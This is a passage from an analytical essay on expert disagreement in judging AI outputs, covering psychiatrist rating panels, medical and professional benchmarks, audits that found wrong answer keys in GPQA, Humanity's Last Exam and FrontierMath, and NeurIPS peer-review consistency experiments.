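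Interviews held after the rating make it unlikely that the long run of identical scores came from someone who had stopped reading. C explained that they gave high scores only to replies that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional, and was surprised that so few did. C thought the reminder mattered because a chatbot cannot know how isolated a user is or whom the user could consult. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

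The interviews also showed broader differences. A first considered whether a reply could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the user would seek help, since a safe but cold reply may drive a person away. C stressed that a reply that suits one cultural community may be wrong for another. All three are defensible ways to practise psychiatry, and the researchers argue that averaging the experts' ratings produces a score that matches nobody's clinical judgment. They doubt that more discussion would have settled the differences.

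The underspecified rubric probably contributed to the disagreement too. Its description of a 2 on boundaries, "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", combines two separate faults, so a reply that has no disclaimer but stays within its role doesn't fit any level exactly. C seems to have applied the first half of the description, while A gave credit for recommending professional care, which appears in the rubric at level 4. A rule that replies without a disclaimer score at most 2 would have closed much of the gap between their scores, though A might still have thought it a bad rule.

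The paper also misreads C's scores on the two harm factors. It treats high scores as meaning more harm, and concludes that C found the replies more dangerous and less helpful than the others did. But in the rubric a 5 means no foreseeable harm. C's scores of 4.73 and 4.78 were the highest of the three, so C saw the least danger. B saw the most potential harm, not the safety-minded A. C's position can still be coherent, because a harmless reply may be inadequate, but it isn't the one the paper describes. More generally, people who explain their scores afterwards may make them sound more principled than they were.

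The psychiatrists often seem to have scored an overall impression rather than judging each of the eight factors separately. Scores for the severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, and B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.901.

The study covers three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, and one field. They read isolated replies without any patient history. B pointed out that the same reply might help one patient and harm another, and that each rater has to imagine the patient. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from missing information. The four models' replies may also have been similar in quality, which would lower the ICC however good the raters were. Because nobody rated the same reply twice, the study can't measure each psychiatrist's consistency, which an index like CWS would require. The researchers present the result as proof that such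 disagreement can occur, and call for replication with other panels.

### Narrower questions about medical replies

Other mental health panels have agreed much more closely on narrower questions. In research by Sentio, a school for psychotherapists, raters checked chatbots' replies to crisis messages for five behaviours, including whether the reply acknowledged the risk and whether it gave a specific resource such as a crisis hotline. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* reports a Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for larger groups of raters, of 0.775. Raters can agree on whether a reply contains a hotline number even if they disagree about how to care for patients. The messages were about suicide, violence and psychosis, so high stakes alone don't prevent agreement.

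In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies about serious mental health situations and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. These figures are raw agreement, not corrected for chance, so they look far better than the three psychiatrists' results. They would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54 if half the replies were desirable, but only about 0.09 to 0.28 if 80% were. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the share of desirable replies, so the figures can't be compared with an ICC.

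HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI medical replies, asked physicians whether a reply met a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians split on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, most of which had only two graders. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two physicians guessing at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. They actually agreed on about 78%, which is better than guessing, but not by a wide margin. OpenAI reported agreement between physicians of 55% to 75%, evidently using a different measure.

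Unlike the psychiatrists, these physicians were about equally strict. Individual physicians' overall leniency explained 2.4% of the variance in the judgments, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians hardly changed the disagreement rate. General strictness may affect answers to a yes/no question about a stated criterion less than it affects ratings on a five-point scale. The physicians may still have had different philosophies, because two equally strict doctors can object to different replies.

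The criterion explained another 15.8% of the variance. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to inconsistency and to physicians reacting differently to particular cases. But their model has no term for the individual reply, so this remainder also includes real differences in quality that the physicians agreed on.

Their most useful finding is that physicians split more often when the user's message lacked context or was ambiguous. A separate group of physicians had tagged some of the messages for uncertainty. The odds of a split were 2.55 times as high for messages with missing context or ambiguity as for messages with no uncertainty, which would raise a 20% chance of a split to 39%. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, the odds were almost the same as with no uncertainty (1.01 times). Giving the graders more information might therefore help more than waiting for researchers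 to settle open medical questions. The effect is limited, though, as missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The physician's specialty and the wording of the criterion also explained little, and software that analysed the full text could not predict which cases would split.

### Professionals who grade finished work

GDPval, another OpenAI benchmark, covers longer pieces of work, such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations, from 44 occupations. Professionals in the relevant occupation compared an AI system's deliverable with a human expert's, without being told which was which, and chose a winner or declared a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report in *GDPval* that agreement between graders was 70.8%, with half credit when one grader saw a tie and the other chose a winner. If wins, losses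 and ties were equally common, graders who guessed would score about 56%.

The paper gives no chance-corrected measure of agreement because its scores are ordered. That is a poor reason, since Krippendorff's alpha can handle ordered scores. The paper also notes that graders agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's.

The highest agreement rate, 94.4%, comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. Evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work as at least as good as the human freelancer's. However, the best agent at the time succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time, because they would both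 reject nearly everything. The researchers had also revised the instructions and checked the evaluators' work until agreement reached at least 85% on a trial set, so high agreement was partly a goal of the process.

The verdicts may still be right. Many of the deliverables were corrupt, incomplete or amateurish, and one agent produced an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues also made two checks that are better evidence than the 94.4% figure. They audited every case in which an evaluator had accepted the AI system's work, and two of them graded 50 randomly chosen projects themselves and found no work that evaluators had wrongly rejected.

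Evaluators agreed less when they compared two AI deliverables. They gave the same answer (first, second or equal) 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing if the three answers were equally common. They chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time, so most disagreements were about whether a difference was big enough to matter.

Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement on acceptance to fall as AI work became more complex. Chance agreement would also fall. If an AI system succeeded on 40% of projects, evaluators who guessed at that rate would agree only about 52% of the time. The 94.4% agreement rate from 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how well evaluators would agree on a much stronger system.

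These panels can't be ranked by their headline numbers, because an ICC of 0.295, a kappa of 0.775 and a raw agreement of 94.4% measure different things. They can be compared by how easily a rater could check the answer. Anyone can see a hotline number or a truncated video, while the choice between two competent designs depends more on taste. The questions that were easiest to check produced the clearest agreement, but such questions can leave out what matters. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists for each project and dropped them because work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. Similarly, a crisis reply could show all five of Sentio's behaviours and still be bad.

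### The same professions without AI

Psychiatrists disagreed about diagnoses long before they began rating chatbots. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) describes a study from around 1970 that compared diagnoses in New York and London. New York psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia in many patients whom London psychiatrists would have diagnosed with manic-depressive illness. This disagreement was systematic, like the gap between raters A and C, and came from different diagnostic habits in the two cities.

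In 1980 American psychiatry adopted explicit diagnostic criteria, partly to make diagnoses more consistent. Before publishing the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-5, the profession tested the new criteria at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports a kappa of 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder (dementia and similar conditions), 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder.

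Three of the 23 diagnoses in these trials had kappas below 0.20, although writers often quote the range as 0.20 to 0.78. A proposed diagnosis of mixed anxiety and depression had a kappa of −0.004, no better than chance. Results also varied by location. Borderline personality disorder had a kappa of 0.75 at one centre and 0.34 at another, and mild neurocognitive disorder ranged from 0.76 to 0.18. Agreement within a single panel may therefore depend as much on where the researchers found their experts as on the profession.

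More structured interviews can produce much higher agreement. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, 60 people completed a standardised interview twice. Kappa was 0.77 for major depression and 0.71 for generalised anxiety disorder, but only 0.29 for social anxiety disorder. Some of the improvement over the field trials may come from the choice of participants, as the field trials deliberately included clinic patients with several disorders or unclear symptoms.

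Other doctors also disagree most about borderline cases. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched 75.3% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for atypia, an abnormality on the border between benign and cancerous.

Diagnosing a patient differs from scoring a chatbot's reply. In the field trials, the two clinicians could ask questions, and a patient might tell them different things, whereas the three psychiatrists all read the same text and could not ask questions. Even so, the field trials make it hard to treat low agreement about AI replies as a sign that experts can no longer reliably judge AI. All 360 replies in the psychiatrist study came from AI, so researchers could test whether AI makes the problem worse by adding replies written by human therapists and seeing whether psychiatrists agree more about those.

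### How many raters a panel needs

A small panel can make a disputed item look settled. Suppose 70% of all qualified experts would accept a certain reply. Two randomly chosen experts would give the same verdict 58% of the time, three would do so 37% of the time, and ten only 3% of the time. HealthBench has a median of two graders per case, so it must contain many cases that look undisputed only because no third physician graded them.

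A small panel also leaves the overall agreement rate uncertain. The psychiatrist study gives an ICC of 0.269 for all factors combined, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.245 to 0.293. An interval this narrow can reflect only the choice of replies, not the choice of psychiatrists. Without C, the largest difference in average scores for boundaries would have been 0.28 points instead of 1.69. A different third psychiatrist might have agreed with A and B, or differed from them even more than C did. Having the same three people rate another thousand replies would not resolve this uncertainty.

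*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes Google research on how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more raters per item. The researchers built a simulator from real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety and similar questions. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and raters per item from 1 to 500, then checked how reliably two AI models could be told apart with each combination. Extra items usually help more than extra raters if the aim is to see how often a model matches the majority label. If the spread of opinion matters, the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and a study often needs more than ten. With the right balance, about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough.

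Even ten may be too few, because raters carry their habits from one item to the next. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that accounting for these habits raises the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety. On a set of toxic comments, the best number rises from 9 to 20 when different groups of raters handle different batches. Neither study used panels of specialists, so the numbers may not apply to psychiatrists, but the problem of rater habits does, as C's long run of 2s illustrates.

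The cost for an expert panel can be estimated from the ICC. The average of k raters' scores has a reliability of:

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

With three psychiatrists, this gives 0.56 for active listening and 0.22 for boundaries. To reach 0.75, the usual threshold for good reliability, researchers would need about 8 psychiatrists for active listening and 32 for boundaries, assuming the added psychiatrists disagreed as much as the first three. A second panel of 32 would produce similar averages. But those averages would show how common each view of disclaimers is among psychiatrists, and wouldn't establish which view is right.

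## Benchmarks checked by experts, and what later audits found

Exam-style benchmarks (standard sets of questions for comparing AI systems) are meant to avoid the problems of rating panels by giving each question one short answer that experts have checked. Later audits of several of the hardest benchmarks found wrong or doubtful answers to a large share of the questions. How far these errors reflect the limits of human judgment depends on how the experts checked the answers and whether anyone could work out the right ones afterwards.

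### Using non-experts to show that a question is hard

GPQA is a test of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. Its makers wanted questions that almost nobody could answer, which makes it hard to know whether the recorded answers are right. They therefore gave each question, without the recorded answer, to experts in the same field and to skilled people from other fields. The non-experts could search the web as much as they liked. According to LabIndex, a website that collects benchmark scores, the experts scored 65% and the non-experts 34%. Random guessing would score 25%.

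The low non-expert score shows that the questions are hard, and the higher expert score is evidence that they have answers. If the recorded answers were arbitrary, knowing the field would not help anyone match them, and the experts would have scored about 25%. But the gap is measured across the whole set, so it would remain even if a few dozen questions were bad.

The experts also disagreed with the recorded answer 35% of the time, so the question writers and the experts who checked the questions can have been at most 82.5% accurate on average. The makers attribute part of the disagreement to mistakes by the checkers. Not counting mistakes that the experts later recognised, they agreed with the recorded answer 74% of the time. In the remaining 26% of cases, the expert may have been wrong without realising it, or the question or its recorded answer may have been faulty.

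A stricter subset, GPQA Diamond, contains 198 questions that both experts answered correctly. This condition should remove most bad questions, but not all. Two experts guessing among four options will both choose the recorded answer once in 16 tries on average, and two who learned the same mistake as the question's writer will always choose it.

### When models pass the experts

AI models now score very high on Diamond. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 84.8% in 2025, and LabIndex gives a top score of 94.3% for mid-2026. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* described GPQA as clearly saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to tell them apart.

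The models' 94% and the experts' 65% come from different sets of questions. The 65% includes questions that the experts got wrong, which Diamond leaves out. The two experts who checked each Diamond question therefore scored 100%. New experts would score lower, because some of the original experts were lucky. The models have probably passed individual experts, but by less than the 29-point difference between the two scores.

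LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that 5% to 10% of Diamond's questions, or 10 to 20 of them, are probably invalid, which puts the highest meaningful score at about 95%. A model that scores 94.3% misses about 11 questions, so the best models may have answered every valid question correctly. If 20 questions are invalid, these models must also have matched the recorded answer on some of the invalid ones, through luck or because the answers had leaked into their training data.

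When models scored 40%, a wrong answer was good evidence that the model didn't know the subject, but now that they score 94%, it may be better evidence that the question is flawed.

It also affects the research that GPQA was meant for. *Safetywashing* (2024) quotes the makers' hope that the test would help "human experts to reliably get truthful information from AI systems that surpass human capabilities". In such experiments, non-experts stand in for people supervising an AI system that knows more than they do, and researchers use the experts' answers to check whether the non-experts judged it correctly. This works only while somebody has an answer more trustworthy than the AI system's. If the best models disagree with the recorded answer, the experts' authority is no longer enough to settle which is right.

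Some auditors look for bad questions in the pattern of models' answers. Stanford AI Lab describes a check that treats a question as suspicious if strong models miss it more often than weak ones, since models that do well on the whole test should also tend to do well on each question. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies a related method, which estimates question difficulty and model ability together, to 19,164 questions from many benchmarks. It flags 874 of them, including 6 of the 165 Diamond questions in the data. If the flags were spread at random, one would expect about 7 or 8 Diamond questions among them.

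On each of the six flagged questions, weak models answer almost at random, while strong models converge on one answer that differs from the recorded one. The paper suggests that the strong models chose a plausible wrong option, as non-experts were supposed to. But a wrong answer key would produce the same pattern, and the paper treats all the Diamond answers as correct because only specialists could check them. On one of the six questions, the strong models chose the answer that recommended analysing every structural form of a molecule but giving priority to those most likely to be biologically active. That sounds more like a judgment about good laboratory practice than a fact, and experts could reasonably differ on it.

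### Choosing questions because models fail them

As models caught up with GPQA, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test meant to stay difficult for longer. Nearly 1,000 contributors from over 500 institutions wrote its questions, which cover more than a hundred subjects, from mathematics to classical ballet (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). About three-quarters of the questions require a short exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice.

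Contributors first had to test their questions on leading AI models of the time. If a question asked for an exact answer, every model had to fail. If it was multiple choice, one model could succeed, since it might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped to improve the questions, and then organisers and expert reviewers picked the best. According to the version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), this left about 6,000 candidates, of which 2,500 became the public test. Others went into a private set, which the organisers use to detect models that have memorised the public questions.

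The reviewers' job was very different from that of the experts who checked GPQA. They could see the answer and the author's explanation, and they didn't have to verify the explanation fully if that would take more than five minutes. They mainly judged whether a question was clear, difficult and suitable for automatic grading. Five minutes is barely enough to understand many research-level questions. So although experts had approved every question, in many cases only the author had worked out the answer.

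A model's failure doesn't show that the recorded answer is right, because a model also "fails" if it answers correctly and the recorded answer is wrong. A question writer would ordinarily take it as a warning if several capable solvers rejected an answer, but here a question could be entered only if that happened. Contributors had a reason to welcome it, because the organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper for anyone with an accepted question.

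### How the filter concentrates wrong answers

Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions and record wrong answers for 50 of them (5%). If a model never matches a wrong recorded answer, all 50 pass the filter. The share of wrong answers among the questions that pass then depends on how many of the 950 sound questions also pass.

If the model fails 90% of the sound questions, 855 of them pass, and wrong answers make up 50 of the 905 that remain, or about 6%. If the model is much better and fails only 10% of the sound questions, just 95 pass, and the 50 wrong answers make up 34% of the remaining 145. In general, if w is the share of wrong answers at the start and f is the share of sound questions that the model fails, the share of wrong answers after filtering is:

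w / (w + (1 − w) × f)

| Sound questions the model fails | Sound questions kept | Wrong answers kept | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 855 | 50 | 6% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 30% | 285 | 50 | 15% |
| 10% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 50 | 84% |

The question writers are equally careful in every row, so the test gets worse only because the model improves. Human review after filtering helps, but it has to be accurate. If reviewers caught half of the wrong answers and rejected no sound questions, the share of questions with wrong answers would fall only from 34% to 21%.

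The assumption that models never match a wrong answer is a little too strong. A model can make the same mistake as the author, or pick the wrong option by chance. If it matched a fifth of the wrong answers, the 34% would become 30%.

According to the published numbers for Humanity's Last Exam, about 19% of attempts (13,000 of 70,000) produced a question that went on to reviewers. If 5% of all attempts had wrong answers and all of those went on to reviewers, they would make up 27% of the questions reviewed. At 2%, they would make up 11%. Writers who were right 95% of the time could therefore have produced a set in which about a quarter of the answers were wrong. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows the original error rate and contributors could revise a question and try again.

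If 5% of an existing test's recorded answers are wrong and a strong model answers 95% of the sound questions correctly, about half of its apparent failures will come from errors in the answer key. Someone who studies only those failures will see experts and AI in constant dispute, and may conclude that the subject has become too hard for people to judge, even though 95% of the answer key is correct.

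### How many of the answers are wrong?

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published the first prominent audit in 2025. It looked for published research that supported or contradicted the recorded answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. For 29% of the questions, give or take 3.7 points, it found directly conflicting evidence in peer-reviewed literature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the audit combined human review with AI analysis.

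One of the questions asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the recorded answer is oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of it have ever existed, that it would probably be a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. Another question asks how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine remains usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment, and the recorded answer is one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the official standard to mean that the one-hour limit applies to vials and that staff should use an ampoule immediately.

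The ampoule answer seems to be wrong, while the oganesson question is a trick question that is underspecified because its answer depends on what counts as a gas and as part of the Earth. The case is weaker against a third recorded answer, which states that adult snakeflies have been seen feeding on nectar. FutureHouse could find no good source for this, but a missing source doesn't contradict the claim, and some contributors drew on unpublished research. The 29% is therefore best understood as the share of answers that a careful reader of the literature would dispute.

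Phan and colleagues, who made the benchmark, responded by reviewing a subset of its biology, chemistry and health questions, and they report an "expert disagreement rate" of about 18%. This rate measures how often reviewers still disputed a question after several of them had looked at it and its author had replied, though others have repeated it as an error rate. If a single dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question, the rate rises to 25%. That is just below the range of FutureHouse's estimate (25.3% to 32.7%), but the 25% also has a margin of error, so the two results are compatible.

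The two sides mostly differ over how to count one expert's objection. The makers have a good argument for requiring more than one, because in several cases one reviewer knew of evidence the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed the recorded answer. But their procedure also gave a say to the question's author, who is not neutral. The true error rate could be above or below 18%.

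The makers report a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set, but the two versions of their paper describe the audit behind this figure differently. Phan and colleagues describe two rounds of 300 questions each, reviewed by experts from leading research universities. The *Nature* version describes two rounds of 200, in which students from top universities solved the questions in full. Solving a question is a much better check than reading its explanation, but a student may not be an expert in the subject. With 200 questions, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way. Because 15.4% of either 200 or 300 is not a whole number of questions, the makers must have made some further adjustment.

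The makers' defence of the remaining questions is also hard to reconcile with their acceptance rules, which require unambiguous answers that experts in the field accept. They attribute some of the disagreement to questions that rest on hands-on research experience, which outside reviewers often can't verify, and to multiple-choice questions that ask only for the most plausible option. Both can be reasonable ways to test knowledge, but if outsiders can't verify an answer, they can't tell whether a mistake is the model's or the question writer's.

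### Repairing the questions

The most thorough audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), comes from a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The team checked all 2,500 questions in two stages. First, outside specialists judged whether the question, the answer and the explanation were each correct. Several AI models also tried to solve each question, with eight attempts counted for each. The team's own experts made the final decision and accepted 668 questions without changes.

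In the second stage, two independent groups of experts proposed repairs for questions that seemed faulty but fixable. AI models generated further repairs, and the team's experts chose a final version that kept the purpose of the original question. This produced 1,143 repaired questions and left the other 689 undecided.

The headline numbers make Humanity's Last Exam look worse than it is. Only 27% of the questions passed unchanged, but the team accepted a question only if there was positive evidence that it was sound, reasoning that a bad question does more harm than a missing one. Many repairs changed only the explanation, which isn't used in scoring, or corrected the notation, so a repaired question did not necessarily have a wrong answer. In computer science, 95% of the faults in the questions themselves were errors of notation or terminology. Faults in the answers, however, were usually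 plain mistakes (about 70% to 97% of them, depending on the subject).

The team tested several models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. The scores give a rough estimate of how many questions had faults that affected grading. The last two columns below cover only the text-only items whose question or answer changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, repaired | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, repaired |
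|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions but only 10 overall. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26% of the total. The same calculation gives 26% for five of the seven models, and 24% and 29% for the other two. So about a quarter of the questions needed a change to the question or answer, which is close to FutureHouse's result for chemistry and biology.

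The repairs raised every model's score but did not change the ranking, except to separate two models that had been tied. In Zhai and colleagues' data, bad questions distorted the absolute scores much more than the ranking, although they warn that such questions distort comparisons between models.

The higher scores are some evidence that the new answers are right, but models helped to produce those answers. A question was more likely to attract attention if models disagreed with its recorded answer, and models proposed some of the new answers. According to the paper, experts made the final decisions, although one prompt in its appendix tells a model that it is "the final adjudicator". Models would therefore tend to agree with the new answers even if some of them were wrong. Individual repairs that anyone can check are better evidence.

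One such repair was to a geometry formula for the size of a certain space in n dimensions. The original answer contradicted a standard result, and the repaired answer is n(n + 1)/2. A mathematician can prove this formula and catch the old error just by working out the first few cases.

Another repair is more debatable. Some AI systems save time by having a draft model propose words, which a target model then accepts or rejects. The question was what acceptance rate to expect if the same model plays both roles. The original answer was slightly below 1, because chips perform the calculations differently in the two roles and the results don't match exactly. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, on the grounds that hardware effects are not part of the theory. The new answer is right in theory, but an engineer who ran the test might well see the old one. The two sides agree on the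 facts, and either answer could have been made correct by adding a few words to the question.

### The undecided questions

Zhai and colleagues left a question undecided if their experts still disagreed after reviewing it, or if settling it would require unusual assumptions, an authoritative source they did not have, or specialist knowledge their experts lacked. They recorded the source of the doubt for each of the 689 undecided questions and the kind of specialist who might resolve it.

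A missing source or specialist is a practical problem, and a dozen people somewhere may know the answer well. Experts who still disagree, however, may be facing a hard question or one with no single answer. The count of 689 is therefore a poor estimate of how many questions humans cannot judge.

The audit's results also depended on the subject. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can usually reproduce each other's results, and generally left doubtful questions in other fields undecided. Among the questions that failed the first stage, the auditors were unsure about roughly three-quarters of the explanations in engineering, the humanities and social science, and they almost never called one definitely wrong. In mathematics, they called about 66% of the explanations wrong. An auditor can prove that a derivation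 is wrong but may have no equally decisive way to reject an interpretation of an ancient inscription, so the higher rate in mathematics doesn't mean that mathematicians wrote worse explanations.

Even in physics, which has well-defined answers, the auditors were unsure about 67% of the explanations in the questions that failed the first stage. Physicists have ways to settle such questions, so a more likely reason is that the team had too few specialists or too little time. Most of its experts had a master's degree or a doctorate, but the questions came from people writing about their own narrow specialities. A different team would probably have left different questions undecided.

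### FrontierMath and the errors that mathematicians missed

Mathematics should be the easiest field for writing a reliable answer key, because a proof can settle any dispute. FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, consists of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The first three tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level.

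Early checks suggested that the errors were manageable. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that early human reviews found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. Value the Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* gives an earlier estimate of 7% to 10%. But there had been warning signs. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed out that the first public example problem made no sense as stated. The problem's author replied that the formula was nonsense and that Epoch AI had now fixed it. Apparently nobody had reported the mistake before, though it was in the problem outsiders were most likely to read.

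In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most flags seemed valid. A thorough human review followed. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of the problems and released a corrected version.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
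|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

If the early reviews looked for the same kinds of error and found them in 5% of the problems, they caught only about one in eight of the flawed problems. That is a poor result, but the task was difficult. Checking a problem properly can take as long as solving it, and a solution that looks right to a mathematician may go wrong in a single line. An AI system can attempt every problem many times and flag each one where its answer differs from the recorded one.

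Epoch AI corrected and kept 135 of the 147 faulty problems, or 92%. Experts had approved many wrong answers or defective questions, but mathematicians could establish the right version once they knew where to look. People could therefore judge nearly all of these problems, although someone who had seen only the disputes between AI models and the answer key might have concluded that they were too hard.

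Epoch AI removed 5 of the 128 faulty problems in Tiers 1–3 (4%) and 7 of the 19 in Tier 4, the hardest (37%), rather than correcting them. This difference is what one would expect if people were getting closer to the limit of what they can check. But the numbers are small, and a problem can be removed for reasons other than an unknown answer, such as the corrected version being too easy.

### What recovery depends on

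Zhai and colleagues repaired 62% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam that they had not accepted in the first stage of their audit, a much lower share than in FrontierMath. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they counted unverified questions along with faulty ones. Still, the difference fits the results within Humanity's Last Exam, where auditors reached clear verdicts in mathematics but few in the humanities.

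A small example shows why mathematics is a favourable case. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, cleaned up Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems. A mathematician read every problem twice and edited 647 of them. The team then had two AI judges mark GPT-5's answers against the answer key, and sampled 100 cases in which the judges disagreed. The dataset was at fault in 14 of these cases, 11 of which had wrong or incomplete reference answers.

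One of these problems asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists only (1, 2), (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 1). But (9, 2) also works, because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17, which divides 9² + 2² = 85. GPT-5 gave a general condition that covers this pair, but one of the AI judges marked the answer wrong because it was instructed to treat the reference answer as correct. Finding all the pairs is hard, but anyone with a calculator can check that (9, 2) is missing from the list.

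The 14% applies only to cases where the two judges disagreed. Those cases are more likely than others to involve a faulty answer, so the figure is not an error rate for the whole dataset. These AI-assisted audits all find errors mostly where a model disagrees with the recorded answer, so they are likely to miss a wrong answer that the models also give. The corrected versions of Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath may therefore still contain errors, and these would inflate the models' scores.

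Benchmarks that don't rely on expert answers can also have faulty answer keys. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used programming benchmark, are broken. Such benchmarks check answers by running tests on the code, but people still have to write the tasks and choose the tests.

One response is to stop relying on recorded answers. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), AI systems try to prove or disprove 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. A program called Lean checks every step of each proof, so no expert needs to know the answer. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). Human judgment still matters in translating each conjecture into Lean's formal language, where a mistake could mean that a correct proof settles a different conjecture. But mathematicians have to check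 only the 68 translated statements, however long and difficult the proofs are.

Few subjects have anything like Lean. For work that no program can grade, Epoch AI suggests relying on the ways people already judge each other, such as asking whether an AI system can win a best-paper award at a scientific conference. Nobody can look up whether a paper deserves the award, so the test's value depends on whether a second group of reviewers would make the same choice.

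## Peer review run twice on the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, ran consistency experiments in 2014 and 2021 to test whether two independent committees would make the same choices. Both committees reviewed the same papers, about a tenth of each year's submissions. The papers predate modern chatbots, so the results show how much experts disagree about difficult work written by people.

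### How the organisers duplicated the papers

Each NeurIPS submission normally goes to at least three reviewers and an area chair, a more senior researcher who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, randomly chose about 170 of the 1,678 submissions to be reviewed twice. They split the reviewers into two groups at random and divided the area chairs by hand, so that both groups had the necessary expertise. Both groups took each of these papers through the whole review process, including a written reply from the authors, who knew about the experiment because they had to answer two sets of reviews. The conference accepted a paper if either group wanted to accept it. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives a fuller analysis of the experiment.

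The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with more papers, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They assigned each chosen paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split them at random between two copies of the paper. The two area chairs reported to different senior area chairs, and nobody who joined one committee later could see the other copy. The committees did not know about the experiment, and staff gave the copies the ID numbers of withdrawn submissions so that the numbering would not reveal them. Authors found out just before they saw their first reviews, and the chairs asked them to respond to each set of reviews independently and tell nobody.

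In both years, the organisers then compared the two committees' recommendations for each paper.

### How often the committees split

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
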